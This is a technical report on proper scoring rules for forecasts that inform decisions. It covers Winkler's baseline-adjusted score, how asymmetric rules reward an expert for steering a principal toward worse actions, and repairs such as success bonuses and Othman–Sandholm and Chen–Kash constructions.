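Winkler wanted a score that reflects what a forecaster knows beyond the base rate. *Who has the best probabilities* (2025) compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who knows only the local frequency of rain and reports it every day averages 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in the wetter place and 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 in the drier one. A skilled forecaster in the wetter place can therefore score worse than an unskilled one in the drier place.

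Meteorologists commonly correct for this with a skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's average penalty improves on the penalty for always reporting the baseline. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) point out in *Evaluating probability forecasts* that this score is not proper, because the outcome changes the baseline's penalty as well as the forecaster's. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and the score covers a single day. If it rains, the forecaster's penalty of (1 − p)² is divided by 0.8² = 0.64. If it stays dry, the penalty of p² is divided by 0.2² = 0.04, so the same error is penalized 16 times as heavily. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 then does best by reporting about 0.06. Over many days this incentive weakens, because one day's weather has little effect on the baseline's average penalty.

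Winkler instead divided each day's improvement by an amount that depends on the baseline and on whether the forecast is above or below it, but not on the outcome. *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) describes Winkler's aim as putting the worst expected score at the probability that corresponds to "knowing nothing".

### The construction

Start from any strictly proper rule (f, g). Winkler's version of it pays

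- (f(p) − f(c))/N after a success,
- (g(p) − g(c))/N after a failure,

where N = f(1) − f(c) if p is at or above c, and N = g(0) − g(c) if p is below c.

The numerator is the report's score minus the baseline's score. The denominator is the improvement over the baseline that a forecaster would have made by being certain and right. A report of c therefore earns 0 whatever the outcome, and a forecaster who is certain and right earns 1.

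*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) credits Winkler with showing that the new rule is strictly proper whenever the original one is. To see why, suppose an expert's belief q is above c. For reports at or above c, the divisor is a fixed positive number, and subtracting f(c) and g(c) does not change the best report. The best of these reports is therefore q, and its expected score is higher than the 0 from reporting c. A report below c is further from q than c is, so its expected score is lower than c's under the original rule and negative under Winkler's. The same argument works for beliefs below c. An expert who believes exactly c scores 0 by reporting c and less than 0 on average by reporting anything else.

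For the quadratic rule, f(1) − f(c) = (1 − c)² and g(0) − g(c) = c². The payments are as follows.

| Report | Payment after a success | Payment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| p ≥ c | ((1 − c)² − (1 − p)²)/(1 − c)² | (c² − p²)/(1 − c)² |
| p < c | ((1 − c)² − (1 − p)²)/c² | (c² − p²)/c² |

With c = 0.5, this is the ordinary quadratic rule multiplied by 4, with 3 subtracted. The penalties can be large when the baseline is low. An expert who reports 0 for an action that then succeeds receives −(2 − c)/c, which is −9 at c = 0.2 and −39 at c = 0.05.

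*PredictaBoard* (2025) uses this quadratic version to rate programs, called assessors, that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The baseline is the model's average accuracy. A model that nearly always fails is easy to predict, so the rule gives an assessor no credit for always forecasting that average. For models with low accuracy, the assessors did not score above 0. The assessors could not have steered, because the benchmark scores every question whatever they predict.

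Lai and colleagues and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* both print the divisor in the general formula with f(p) where f(1) belongs and g(p) where g(0) belongs, so anyone who copies the formula from a later paper should check it. With this error, every report above c scores exactly 1 after a success, while the penalty for a failure grows with the report. An expert who believes more than c therefore does best by reporting only slightly more than c. With the quadratic rule, c = 0.2 and a belief of 0.5, the printed formula gives an average score of 0.23 for reporting 0.5 and 0.37 for reporting 0.21.

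### The rain forecasts

Winkler tried the quadratic version on 12-to-24-hour precipitation forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for 20 cities between April 1966 and September 1983. Lai and colleagues report that the correlation with the average frequency of precipitation was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's score.

The high figure for the Brier score is expected, because a forecaster who always reports the baseline has an average squared error of c(1 − c), which rises with c up to one half. Winkler's score depended less on the climate, as he intended. The remaining correlation of 0.44 need not be a fault in the rule, since forecasters may have been more skilled in some climates than in others.

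Lai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one-day-ahead forecasts for six cities, from Las Vegas to Portland, between 2005 and 2009, with a baseline from the three years before. The slope against the frequency of rain was 0.95 for the skill score and 0.12 for Winkler's score. Six cities is a small sample, and if the calculation used the divisor as printed, the 0.12 does not describe Winkler's own rule. The confidence intervals were much wider for cities where it rained on fewer than a tenth of days.

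These results favor Winkler's rule for comparing forecasters who work in different climates. But no forecaster could choose which city's weather would count towards their score.

### Why the rules fail under the max rule

Under the ordinary quadratic rule, an expert who believes p earns (p − c)² more on average by reporting p than by reporting c. Dividing by N gives the honest expected score under Winkler's version:

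- T(p) = ((p − c)/(1 − c))² if p ≥ c,
- T(p) = ((c − p)/c)² if p < c.

The curve falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = c, then rises to 1 at p = 1. The rule therefore fails the test for every c strictly between 0 and 1. It also fails when built from any other strictly proper rule, because every version gives a score of 1 to a certain and correct forecast of failure and 0 to a report of c, so T is higher at 0 than at c.

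Suppose c = 0.2, action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.05. If the expert reports both honestly, the principal takes A. The expert gets 0.609 if it succeeds and −0.328 if it fails, which averages

(0.3/0.8)² = 0.14.

If the expert reports 0.04 for A and an honest 0.05 for B, the principal takes B. The expert gets 0.9375 if B fails, as it almost certainly will, and −6.5625 if it succeeds. The average is

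(0.15/0.2)² = 0.56.

The expert's expected pay quadruples, while the principal's chance of success falls from 50% to 5%. The logarithmic version leads to the same choice, with averages of 0.14 for A and 0.42 for B.

The expert still forecasts B honestly, because Winkler's rule is strictly proper for a single event. This makes the score misleading as well as harmful, since a principal who used it to measure skill would rate the steering expert well above an honest one with the same beliefs.

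The rule works as Winkler designed it. When one action in five normally succeeds, someone who can identify an almost certain failure has information that the baseline lacks. A weather forecaster deserves credit for the equivalent knowledge about a dry day. A firm could also use such knowledge to avoid a campaign that would fail, but the rule rewards the forecaster only if the firm runs the campaign and it fails.

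### When the expert has no reason to steer

Let a be the probability of success for the better action and b the probability for the worse one. If both are above c, the better action pays more. If both are below c, the worse one does. If b is below c and a is above it, the worse action pays more when (c − b)/c is greater than (a − c)/(1 − c). Since these fractions equal 1 − b/c and 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − c), the condition becomes

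b/c < (1 − a)/(1 − c).

This inequality is also correct when both probabilities lie on the same side of c, so it is the exact condition for the quadratic version. The left side compares the worse action's chance of success with the baseline chance of success, and the right side compares the better action's chance of failure with the baseline chance of failure. At c = 0.5 the condition reduces to a + b < 1, as under the symmetric rules.

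Solving for c shows that the expert steers whenever the baseline is above b/(1 − a + b). The table applies this condition to the beliefs from the previous section and to the example above.

| Beliefs for A and B | Expert steers if c is above | Choice at c = 0.2 | Choice at c = 0.5 | Choice at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.45 | 0.529 | A | A | B |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.429 | A | B | B |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.333 | A | B | B |
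| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.333 | A | B | B |
| 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.091 | B | B | B |

Lowering the baseline never creates a reason to steer where there was none. With more than two actions, the condition applies to the highest and lowest probabilities, as it does for symmetric rules.

If the principal knows that every action succeeds with probability at least c, the expert has no reason to steer the decision, just as under symmetric rules when every action has at least a 50% chance of success. With c = 0.2, a firm needs to know only that each of its campaigns has at least a 20% chance of reaching the sales target.

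To use this protection, the firm must set c no higher than the success rate of its worst campaign. But Winkler's purpose calls for setting c to the average success rate. Unless all the campaigns are equally good, at least one then falls below c, and when c is low, a campaign slightly below it can earn the expert a higher expected score than one well above it. At c = 0.2, a campaign with a 15% chance of success has an expected score of 0.0625, and a campaign above c needs a 40% chance to match it. An expert choosing between campaigns at 15% and 39% would steer the firm to the one at 15%.

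Under the max rule, the firm has to use one formula for every action, and therefore one baseline. If it sets a separate baseline for each action, as a meteorologist does for each city, the expert may prefer the worse action. Suppose campaigns like A have succeeded half the time and campaigns like B a tenth of the time, so the firm sets c = 0.5 for A and c = 0.1 for B. An expert who believes 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B expects a score of (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04 if the firm runs A and (0.35/0.9)² ≈ 0.15 if it runs B. Both campaigns are above their baselines, but the expert steers the firm to B because it exceeds its baseline by more, even though A is more likely to succeed.

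### What steering costs at different baselines

These calculations are original to this report and extend the one for symmetric rules. Suppose again that n actions have independent probabilities of success, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the firm uses the quadratic version of Winkler's rule.

Let u be the distance of an action's probability from c, as a share of the greatest distance possible on that side. Then T = u², so the expert steers to the action with the largest u. A probability lies above c with chance 1 − c and below it with chance c. In both cases u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the largest of the n values averages n/(n + 1), and its size does not depend on which side it came from. The chosen action's probability is c + (1 − c)u if it is above the baseline and c − cu if it is below. Weighting these by 1 − c and c gives an average of c + (1 − 2c)u, so the average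 chance of success is

c + (1 − 2c) n/(n + 1).

| Number of actions | Honest advice | Steering, c = 0.2 | Steering, c = 0.5 | Steering, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.5 | 0.350 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.745 | 0.5 | 0.255 |

Choosing at random would succeed half the time. Steered advice succeeds more often than that if c is below one half and less often if c is above it. The principal loses c(n − 1)/(n + 1) compared with honest advice, so the loss is proportional to the baseline.

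The uniform assumption makes c = 0.2 look safer than it would be in the setting Winkler had in mind, where the baseline is the average success rate. Suppose the probabilities are instead uniform between 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2. With two actions, honest advice succeeds with probability 0.267 on average, random choice with probability 0.2 and steered advice with probability 0.159. With ten actions, the probability rises to 0.364 for honest advice and falls to 0.038 for steered advice. Success probabilities above the baseline are at most a quarter of the way from c to 1, while those below it can be almost all the way from c to 0, so the expert usually steers the principal to one of the worst actions.

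### Other asymmetric rules

Some other asymmetric rules have the same fault. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) derives a proper rule that charges c if a report above c is followed by a failure, 1 − c if a report at or below c is followed by a success, and nothing otherwise. An honest expert's expected charge is c(1 − p) when p is above c and (1 − c)p when p is below it. This charge is highest at p = c and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so T again falls and then rises. The expert's expected charge is lower under the worse action exactly when b/c < (1 − a)/(1 − c), which is also the condition for Winkler's quadratic rule. This rule also gives a weaker guarantee about the action taken, because all reports on the same side of c receive the same score.

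Asymmetry can even make steering worse. *Who has the best probabilities* describes a proper score for an earthquake forecaster that pays 1 − p whether or not there is an earthquake, and adds ln p, which is negative, if there is one. The honest expected score is

T(p) = 1 − p + p ln p,

and its slope is ln p, which is negative for every p below 1. If a firm used this rule to pay for forecasts of success, the expert would always steer it to the campaign most likely to fail.

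The same rule would suit a principal who wanted to avoid the event. Suppose a developer asks for the chance of an earthquake at each of two building sites and builds at the one with the lower forecast. If the true chances are 0.1 and 0.02, an honest expert expects a score of 0.67 from the riskier site and 0.90 from the safer one, so the expert has no reason to steer the developer to the riskier site.

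## Building a rule that works for two outcomes

The rules that failed in the last two sections all pay an expert well for correctly forecasting a failure. A crude fix is to pay only for success. Suppose the firm pays the expert 1 unit if the campaign it runs reaches the sales target and nothing if it doesn't, whatever the expert reported. The expert's expected pay is then the true probability that the chosen campaign succeeds. An expert who believes A has a 0.6 chance of success and B has a 0.45 chance expects to earn 0.6 units if the firm runs A and 0.45 if it runs B, so the expert wants A to have the higher forecast.

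This payment gets the firm the right campaign but no usable probability, because reporting 0.99 and 0.01 earns the expert the same 0.6 as reporting the truth. The firm can't tell whether A is worth running or how much stock to order for it. To learn that, the firm has to make pay depend on the reported number without giving the expert a reason to prefer a worse campaign.

### The conditions on f and g

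Othman and Sandholm worked out which differentiable payments do this under the max rule. They gave two conditions, which must hold for every p between 0 and 1:

- f′(p)/g′(p) = (p − 1)/p,
- f(p) > g(p).

The first condition, for accuracy, is that an expert who believes p and reports p has nothing to gain from a tiny change in the report. This means p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, which rearranges to the ratio above. The second condition concerns the choice of action. The slope of T is f(p) − g(p), so T rises with p if a success always pays more than a failure.

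Chen and Kash noticed that Othman and Sandholm's proof also relies on a third condition, which they had left unstated:

p f″(p) + (1 − p) g″(p) < 0.

Without it, the honest report could be the worst one. Take f(p) = 3 − 2p + p² and g(p) = p². The ratio of their slopes, f′(p)/g′(p), is (2p − 2)/(2p), as required, and f exceeds g by 3 − 2p, which is always positive. But an expert who believes the probability is 0.5 expects a score of 1.25 from reporting 0.5 and 1.5 from reporting 1.

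To see why the three conditions are enough, let w(p) = f′(p) − g′(p). Differentiating the equation p f′ + (1 − p) g′ = 0 gives

w(p) = −(p f″(p) + (1 − p) g″(p)),

so the third condition says that w is positive. Solving the same equation together with the definition of w gives

f′(p) = (1 − p) w(p), g′(p) = −p w(p).

Now suppose the expert believes that the action taken will succeed with probability q. The slope of expected pay with respect to the report p is

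q f′(p) + (1 − q) g′(p) = (q − p) w(p).

The expert's expected score rises as the report increases to q and falls beyond it, so the honest report beats all others. Since T also rises with q, the expert does best when the principal takes the action with the highest true probability.

The formulas for f′ and g′ also provide a method of design. The principal can choose any positive function w, set both payments to 0 at p = 0, and add up the slopes from there:

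f(p) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) w(t) dt, g(p) = −∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt.

The result satisfies all three conditions. The function w, which is the second derivative of T, determines how large the penalty for an inaccurate report is at each probability.

### Othman and Sandholm's rule

The simplest choice is a constant. With w = 2, the integrals give Othman and Sandholm's rule from the earlier examples:

f(p) = 2p − p², g(p) = −p², T(p) = p².

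If the action taken has a true probability of q and the expert reports r for it, expected pay is 2qr − r², or

q² − (q − r)².

The first term depends only on which action the principal takes, so the expert lowers it by steering the principal to a worse one. The second term depends only on how accurately the expert forecast that action's outcome, so misstating the forecast lowers it.

The table uses the beliefs from Othman and Sandholm's example, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

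| Strategy | Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steering to B | 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Exaggerating A | 0.7 | 0.25 | A | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Exaggerating B | 0.5 | 0.6 | B | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.06 |

The lie in the second row cuts the expert's expected pay by three quarters under this rule, whereas it raised expected pay from 0.75 to 0.8125 under the ordinary quadratic rule.

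Under this rule the expert owes money after every failure, up to 1 unit for a report of 1. A firm that can't collect from its experts can add a fixed fee of 1 to both payments, which then range from 0 to 2. The fee doesn't change the expert's incentives, but the firm pays it every time. If no action could plausibly succeed more than a tenth of the time, the firm can refuse reports above 0.1, which reduces the fee it needs to 0.01.

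### Repairing an existing rule with a success bonus

A principal who already uses a strictly proper rule can repair it by adding a success bonus, a fixed payment k made whenever the outcome is achieved, whatever the expert reported. This repair is original to this report.

Like any fixed sum added to f, the bonus leaves the best report for the action taken unchanged. But it does change which action the expert prefers, because the honest expected score becomes

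T(p) + kp.

The test f(0) ≥ g(0) now becomes f(0) + k ≥ g(0), so the curve rises throughout exactly when

k ≥ g(0) − f(0).

The principal can find the smallest sufficient bonus by checking what the rule pays for a report of 0. The repaired rule combines the two payments already discussed, a lump sum that makes the expert want the principal to take the best action and a score that makes the expert report that action's probability correctly.

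The table applies the formula to several common rules. One of them, the spherical rule, divides the probability reported for the outcome that happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) lists the three rules in its title as the most popular.

| Rule | Pay for a report of 0, after success | Pay for a report of 0, after failure | Smallest bonus |
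|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier's original penalty | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spherical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winkler's quadratic, baseline c | 1 − 2/c | 1 | 2/c |
| Logarithmic | −∞ | 0 | none is enough |

The bonus has to be in the same units as the score. If the quadratic rule pays $1,000 per unit, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

A smaller bonus prevents some steering but not all. Under the quadratic rule with a bonus of k, the expert gains by steering the principal from an action with success probability a to a worse one with success probability b exactly when a + b < 1 − k. With k = 0.5, an expert who believes the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25 reports honestly, but one who believes they are 0.3 and 0.1 still steers. If the principal knows that every action succeeds at least 20% of the time, a bonus of 0.6 is enough to prevent all steering.

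With the full bonus of 1, the quadratic rule pays 1 + 2p − p² for a success and 1 − p² for a failure. This is Othman and Sandholm's rule with a fixed fee of 1.

Winkler's quadratic rule gives the same result when the baseline c shrinks to 0. At c = 0, its payments for reports at or above the baseline become 2p − p² and −p², and there is no longer a range of probabilities over which T falls. At any baseline above 0, the rule still needs a bonus, which grows as the baseline falls, from 4 at c = 0.5 to 10 at c = 0.2 and 40 at c = 0.05. As c falls, T still has to drop from 1 to 0 but does so over a shorter range, so the drop is steeper.

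A principal who chose Winkler's rule to measure skill may not want a bonus of 10 in the score, because an expert who reports the baseline would no longer score 0. The principal can pay the expert with the bonus included and leave it out when comparing the expert with others. This works as long as the expert cares about the pay and not the comparison.

No finite bonus repairs the logarithmic rule completely, because the slope of its T, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls without limit as p approaches 0. If the principal can exclude probabilities below some small e, the smallest sufficient bonus is

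k = ln((1 − e)/e).

The bonus is 2.94 for e = 0.05, 4.60 for e = 0.01 and 6.91 for e = 0.001. With the bonus for e = 0.01, the expert who believes the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25 expects to score 1.60 by reporting honestly and 0.59 by steering.

The principal may be wrong to rule out such low probabilities, but can guard against this by treating every report below e as a report of e. With the smallest sufficient bonus, a report of e pays the same whether the action succeeds or fails. The expert therefore expects the same pay from every action with a true probability below e, and more from any action above it. The expert may still be careless in choosing between two actions below e, but a slightly larger bonus makes the expert prefer the one more likely to succeed.

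### A principal who wants a margin before switching

If campaign B costs more than campaign A, the firm may want to run B only when its chance of success is at least 10 percentage points higher. As an earlier example showed, under Othman and Sandholm's rule the expert can profit by getting the firm to run B when the difference is smaller than that.

Chen and Kash give a construction that handles this policy and many others. The principal chooses a strictly convex curve for each action, G_A(p) for A and G_B(p) for B, representing how desirable the action is when it succeeds with probability p. The principal takes the action whose curve is higher at the probability reported for that action, then computes the payments from that curve in the usual way, with G_A or G_B in place of T.

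The proof has the same two steps as the proof for the max rule. If the principal takes A, the expert's expected pay is at most G_A(q_A), where q_A is A's true probability. An honest report earns the highest value that any action's curve takes at its true probability, which is at least G_A(q_A). The expert therefore loses expected pay by misstating the forecast for the action taken, or by steering the principal to an action that is less desirable on the principal's measure.

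If every action has the curve p², the result is Othman and Sandholm's rule. If every action has the curve (1 − p)² instead, the principal takes the action with the lowest forecast, which suits a developer choosing the site less likely to have an earthquake. The payments are then −(1 − p)² if the earthquake happens and 1 − p² if it does not.

For the margin, the firm can use

G_A(p) = (p + 0.1)², G_B(p) = p².

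B's curve is higher exactly when B's forecast exceeds A's by more than 0.1. The payments work out as follows.

| Campaign run | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Honest expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 + 2p − p² | 0.01 − p² | (p + 0.1)² |
| B | 2p − p² | −p² | p² |

The firm pays the expert according to Othman and Sandholm's rule whichever campaign it runs. If it runs A, it adds a fee of 0.01, plus a bonus of 0.2 if A succeeds. An expert who believes A has a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.58 chance now expects 0.36 from an honest report, which leads the firm to run A, and 0.3364 from steering the firm to B. If the expert instead believes B has a 0.65 chance, an honest report leads the firm to run B, and the expert expects 0.4225.

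The payments jump at the point of switching, as the boundary result requires. With forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the expert gets 0.96 or −0.24 if the firm runs A, and 0.84 or −0.36 if it runs B. A pays 0.12 more after either outcome, which makes up for its lower chance of success, so the expert expects 0.36 from both.

The costs determine the size of the margin. If reaching the sales target is worth $100,000 and B costs $10,000 more than A, B is worth choosing only if it raises the probability of success by more than 10 percentage points. With more than two campaigns, the firm can calculate d for each one, which is its extra cost over the cheapest campaign as a share of the value of success. It then uses the curve (p + D − d)² for that campaign, where D is the largest d. The campaign with the highest value on its curve also has the highest p − d, so it is the firm's best choice. The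 firm has to fix the costs before it sees the forecasts, because the costs determine the contract.

### Setting the stakes

Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an expert who reports r for an action with a true probability of p lowers their expected score by (p − r)². At $1,000 per unit, an error of 5 percentage points costs the expert $2.50 on average, 10 points costs $10, and 20 points costs $40. The direction of the error makes no difference, and Bickel cites a proof by Savage that, with two outcomes, only the quadratic rule has this symmetry. Under the logarithmic rule, an expert who believes 0.1 and reports 0.01 expects to lose 0.144, while one who believes 0.01 and reports 0.1 expects to lose 0.071. Adding a success bonus does not change any of these losses.

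An expert who steers the principal from an action with probability a of success to one with probability b loses a² − b², or (a − b)(a + b), in expected score. The loss therefore depends on how likely the actions are to succeed as well as on the difference between their probabilities.

| True probabilities | Cost of steering | At $1,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.0185 | $18.50 |
| 0.50 and 0.49 | 0.0099 | $9.90 |
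| 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.0005 | $0.50 |

The last row is the most worrying because an oil company that drills the 2% site instead of the 3% site loses a third of its chance of finding oil, while the expert who caused this loses 50 cents.

A principal who doesn't know how likely the actions are to succeed can plan for the worst case. If the better action is d more likely to succeed than the worse one, an expert who steers the principal to the worse one loses at least d² in expected score, and exactly d² when the worse action is certain to fail. To make the expert lose at least $50 for any steering that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the principal has to pay $50/0.05² = $20,000 per unit of score. If every action succeeds at least 40% of the time, about $1,180 per unit is enough.

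The principal can also discourage steering by paying a larger success bonus than honesty strictly requires. An extra bonus of k adds k(a − b) to the cost of steering, however unlikely success is. Suppose the oil company wants to pay at most $1,000 for a success. It could use half of this for a fixed success bonus and half for Othman and Sandholm's rule, so that, in thousands of dollars, a success pays 0.5 + (2p − p²)/2 and a failure pays −p²/2. Steering from the 3% site to the 2% site then costs the expert $5.25 instead of 50 cents. The drawbacks are that misreporting the forecast for the site drilled costs the expert only half as much as before, and that the honest expert's expected pay rises from $0.90 to $15.45.

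Multiplying the original rule by 10.5 would make steering equally costly, with expected pay of only $9.45. But an expert who reported 1 could then win or lose $10,500. If the company can rule out reports above 0.1, the most the expert can owe is $105, and the larger multiple becomes the better choice.

The principal can also put more of the stakes on the probabilities that matter, by changing w. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, recommend fitting the rule to the forecasting problem in this way, and study a family of rules with

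w(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

If α = β = 1, w is constant and the rule is quadratic. If β is larger than α, the stakes are higher for low probabilities. Take α = 1 and β = 3, and multiply by 4 so that a success still pays at most 1. Building the payments up from 0 gives

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴, g(p) = −2p² + (8/3)p³ − p⁴.

An expert who reports 0.08 when the true probability is 0.03 now loses 0.0044 instead of 0.0025, and one who steers from 0.03 to 0.02 loses about twice as much as before. The tradeoff is that an expert who reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.9 loses only 0.00009, so the principal can't expect experts to take much care over high forecasts.

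Taken further, this produces a rule that is still strictly proper but barely separates some very different forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers find that with α = 30 and β = 90, a forecaster who always reports 0.85 gets practically the same score as one who always reports 0.5. They call such a rule "practically non-strict".

The choice of w also matters if the principal uses past scores to decide which expert to hire. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings under the quadratic and logarithmic rules had a correlation of only 0.15. One volunteer, whose forecasts were often extreme, came third under the quadratic rule and last under the logarithmic one. Ten people are too few to show how large such differences usually are, but the example is a reason to choose w before looking at anyone's record.

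## More than two outcomes: paying in shares of the result

A firm may care how much a campaign earns, not only whether it meets a sales target. Suppose the principal assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. For the firm, utility could be profit in units of $100,000. If the only outcomes are success and failure, with utilities 1 and 0, expected utility is the probability of success, so the principal is following the max rule.

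### Why scoring the whole forecast fails

The firm could ask for the probability of every outcome and pay by the quadratic rule. The payment is twice the probability reported for the outcome that happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. An honest expert's expected payment is the sum of the squares, which is high when the result is easy to predict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer apply this rule to a good action with m equally likely results and a bad action that always leads to the same bad result. The expert expects m × (1/m)² = 1/m from the good action and 1 from the bad one, and therefore recommends the bad one.

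With two outcomes, a success bonus repairs the quadratic rule. With three, the natural counterpart, adding k times the utility obtained, does not. Suppose campaign A earns 2 with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise, while campaign B earns 1 for certain. A is better by 0.02 on average, but its expected quadratic score is 0.5002 and B's is 1. The expert prefers A only if 0.02k exceeds 0.4998, so k must be at least about 25. If A's chance of earning 2 were 0.505, its advantage would halve and k would have to be at least about 50. No k is large enough for every case, because A's advantage can be arbitrarily small while B's result stays much easier to predict.

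### What a payment can elicit

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem affects every payment that rewards accuracy about the whole distribution. They consider the case where the expert recommends an action and forecasts only its result, and they call a payment proper if no other report has a higher expected payment than an honest one. A proper payment can make honesty strictly best for the recommended action's expected utility, but not for the variance of the result or the probability of a particular outcome.

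The first of the proof's two steps shows that an honest expert must expect the same pay from any two actions with the same expected utility. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 1 and 2, and compare a certain utility of 1 with a gamble that gives 2 with probability r and 0 otherwise. The expert must expect at least as much pay from the certain 1 as from any gamble with r below one half, or they would recommend the worse action. For the same reason, they must expect no more from it than from any gamble with r above one half. An honest expert's expected pay is convex in the probabilities, so it doesn't jump as r passes one half, and the expert must expect the same pay from the certain 1 and the even gamble. The same comparison works for any distribution whose mean lies strictly between the worst and best utilities.

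The second step shows that the expert loses nothing by reporting a false distribution with the right mean. For example, we can take three distributions over the utilities 0, 1 and 2, each with a mean of 1.

| Distribution | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's belief, P | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The false report, R | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A third distribution, S | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

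Because R is the average of P and S, the expected pay from reporting R when R is true is the average of the expected pay from reporting R when P is true and when S is true. Neither of these two amounts can exceed honest pay, which is the same for all three distributions by the first step. Their average equals honest pay, so both must equal it. An expert who believes P can therefore report R without lowering their expected pay. The argument works for any false report that has the same mean as the expert's belief and gives some probability to every outcome the expert thinks possible.

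The firm can therefore pay for an honest forecast of a campaign's expected profit, but it cannot use the same contract to reward an accurate forecast of the chance that the campaign earns nothing. This limit applies only to results that depend on the recommendation. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principal also observes some evidence before acting, and can use an ordinary strictly proper rule to pay separately for a forecast of that evidence.

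### Testing Chen and Kash's rule

For a principal who maximises expected utility, Chen and Kash proposed the payment

2U·u(o) − U²,

where U is the reported expected utility of the action taken and u(o) is the utility of the outcome. They stated in 2011 that this payment is quasi-strictly proper even with more than two outcomes. By their own definition, a report must then earn strictly less than an honest one if it misstates any probability for the action taken.

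Suppose campaign A earns 1 for certain and campaign B earns 0.5 on average. An honest expert reports U = 1 for A, the firm runs A, and the expert receives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. If the expert instead reports that A has an even chance of earning 0 or 2, U is still 1, so the firm still runs A, which earns 1, and the expert still receives 1. The expert has misstated the probabilities of all three outcomes without losing anything, so the statement is wrong.

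The lemma that Chen and Kash rely on requires a function that is strictly convex in the action's whole distribution. U² is strictly convex in the expected utility U, but not in the distribution, because it has the same value for all distributions with the same expected utility. With two outcomes of different utility, the expected utility determines the distribution, so the statement is correct. With more outcomes, the expert still does strictly best by recommending the best action and reporting its expected utility, provided that no utility is negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem implies that no other payment can elicit the full distribution in this case either.

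In the 2014 paper that grew partly out of this work, Chen and colleagues show how to elicit a recommendation and a full forecast when a strictly convex function of the distribution represents the principal's preferences. They neither repeat nor correct the earlier statement, and they leave open which preferences meet this condition. The theorem implies that expected-utility preferences do not meet it when there are three or more outcomes.

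A firm can get around the limit if the expert is genuinely unsure of the firm's utility. Suppose the expert thinks the firm is equally likely to care about the size of its profit or only about whether it makes one, so the three outcomes are worth either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1. The firm records its true utility in a sealed document, collects full distributions, and then acts and pays according to the document. An expert who reports an even chance of the first and third outcomes when the second is certain gets the mean right under the first utility, but reports 0.5 instead of 1 under the second. As under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the loss is the square of the error, so the expert expects to lose 0.25 half the time by lying. If the two utilities favor different actions, each action's forecast affects the payment only under the utility that selects it.

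### Rescaling the utilities

Let m be the reported mean for the action taken and y the utility obtained, so that the score is 2my − m². This is Othman and Sandholm's rule with means in place of probabilities, so an expert with a true mean of μ expects

μ² − (m − μ)².

An honest report earns μ², which rises with μ only when μ is positive. If campaign A loses 1 on average and campaign B loses 3, the expert expects to earn 1 if the firm runs A and 9 if it runs B. The expert can get the firm to run B, the campaign that loses more, by reporting −4 for A and −3 for B.

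The firm can prevent this by adding a constant to every utility so that the worst possible outcome is worth 0. If no campaign can lose more than 3, the firm adds 3. Campaigns A and B then have mean utilities of 2 and 0, and the expert expects to be paid 4 if the firm chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. The constant does not change which campaign is best for the firm. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume positive means when they present this rule, though their version pays half as much.

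If the firm cannot put a limit on its losses, it can treat every negative report as 0. The expert then expects a payment of 0 from an action with a negative mean and μ² from one with a positive mean μ, so a worse action never pays more. The expert has no reason to choose carefully between two campaigns that are both expected to lose money, but this does no harm if the firm can decline to run either.

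### Selling shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe all the proper payments for this problem. For a given report, pay must be a straight-line function of the utility obtained, because distributions with the same mean have to earn the same expected pay. The slope cannot be negative. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* points out that pay proportional to the exponential of utility would make an expert favor risk. For example, if pay were e^u for utility u, a certain utility of 1 would earn the expert about 2.72, while an even chance of 0 or 1.9 would earn about 3.84 on average, despite its lower mean utility of 0.95.

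We can read the slope of the line as the number of shares the expert holds in the project. Each share pays the expert 1 per unit of utility the principal obtains. The rest of the payment is what the expert pays for the shares. The simplest contract gives the expert a fixed number of shares for free. Like a flat payment for success, this gets the principal the right action but no usable forecast. To learn the expected utility, the principal sells shares at a price that rises with each purchase.

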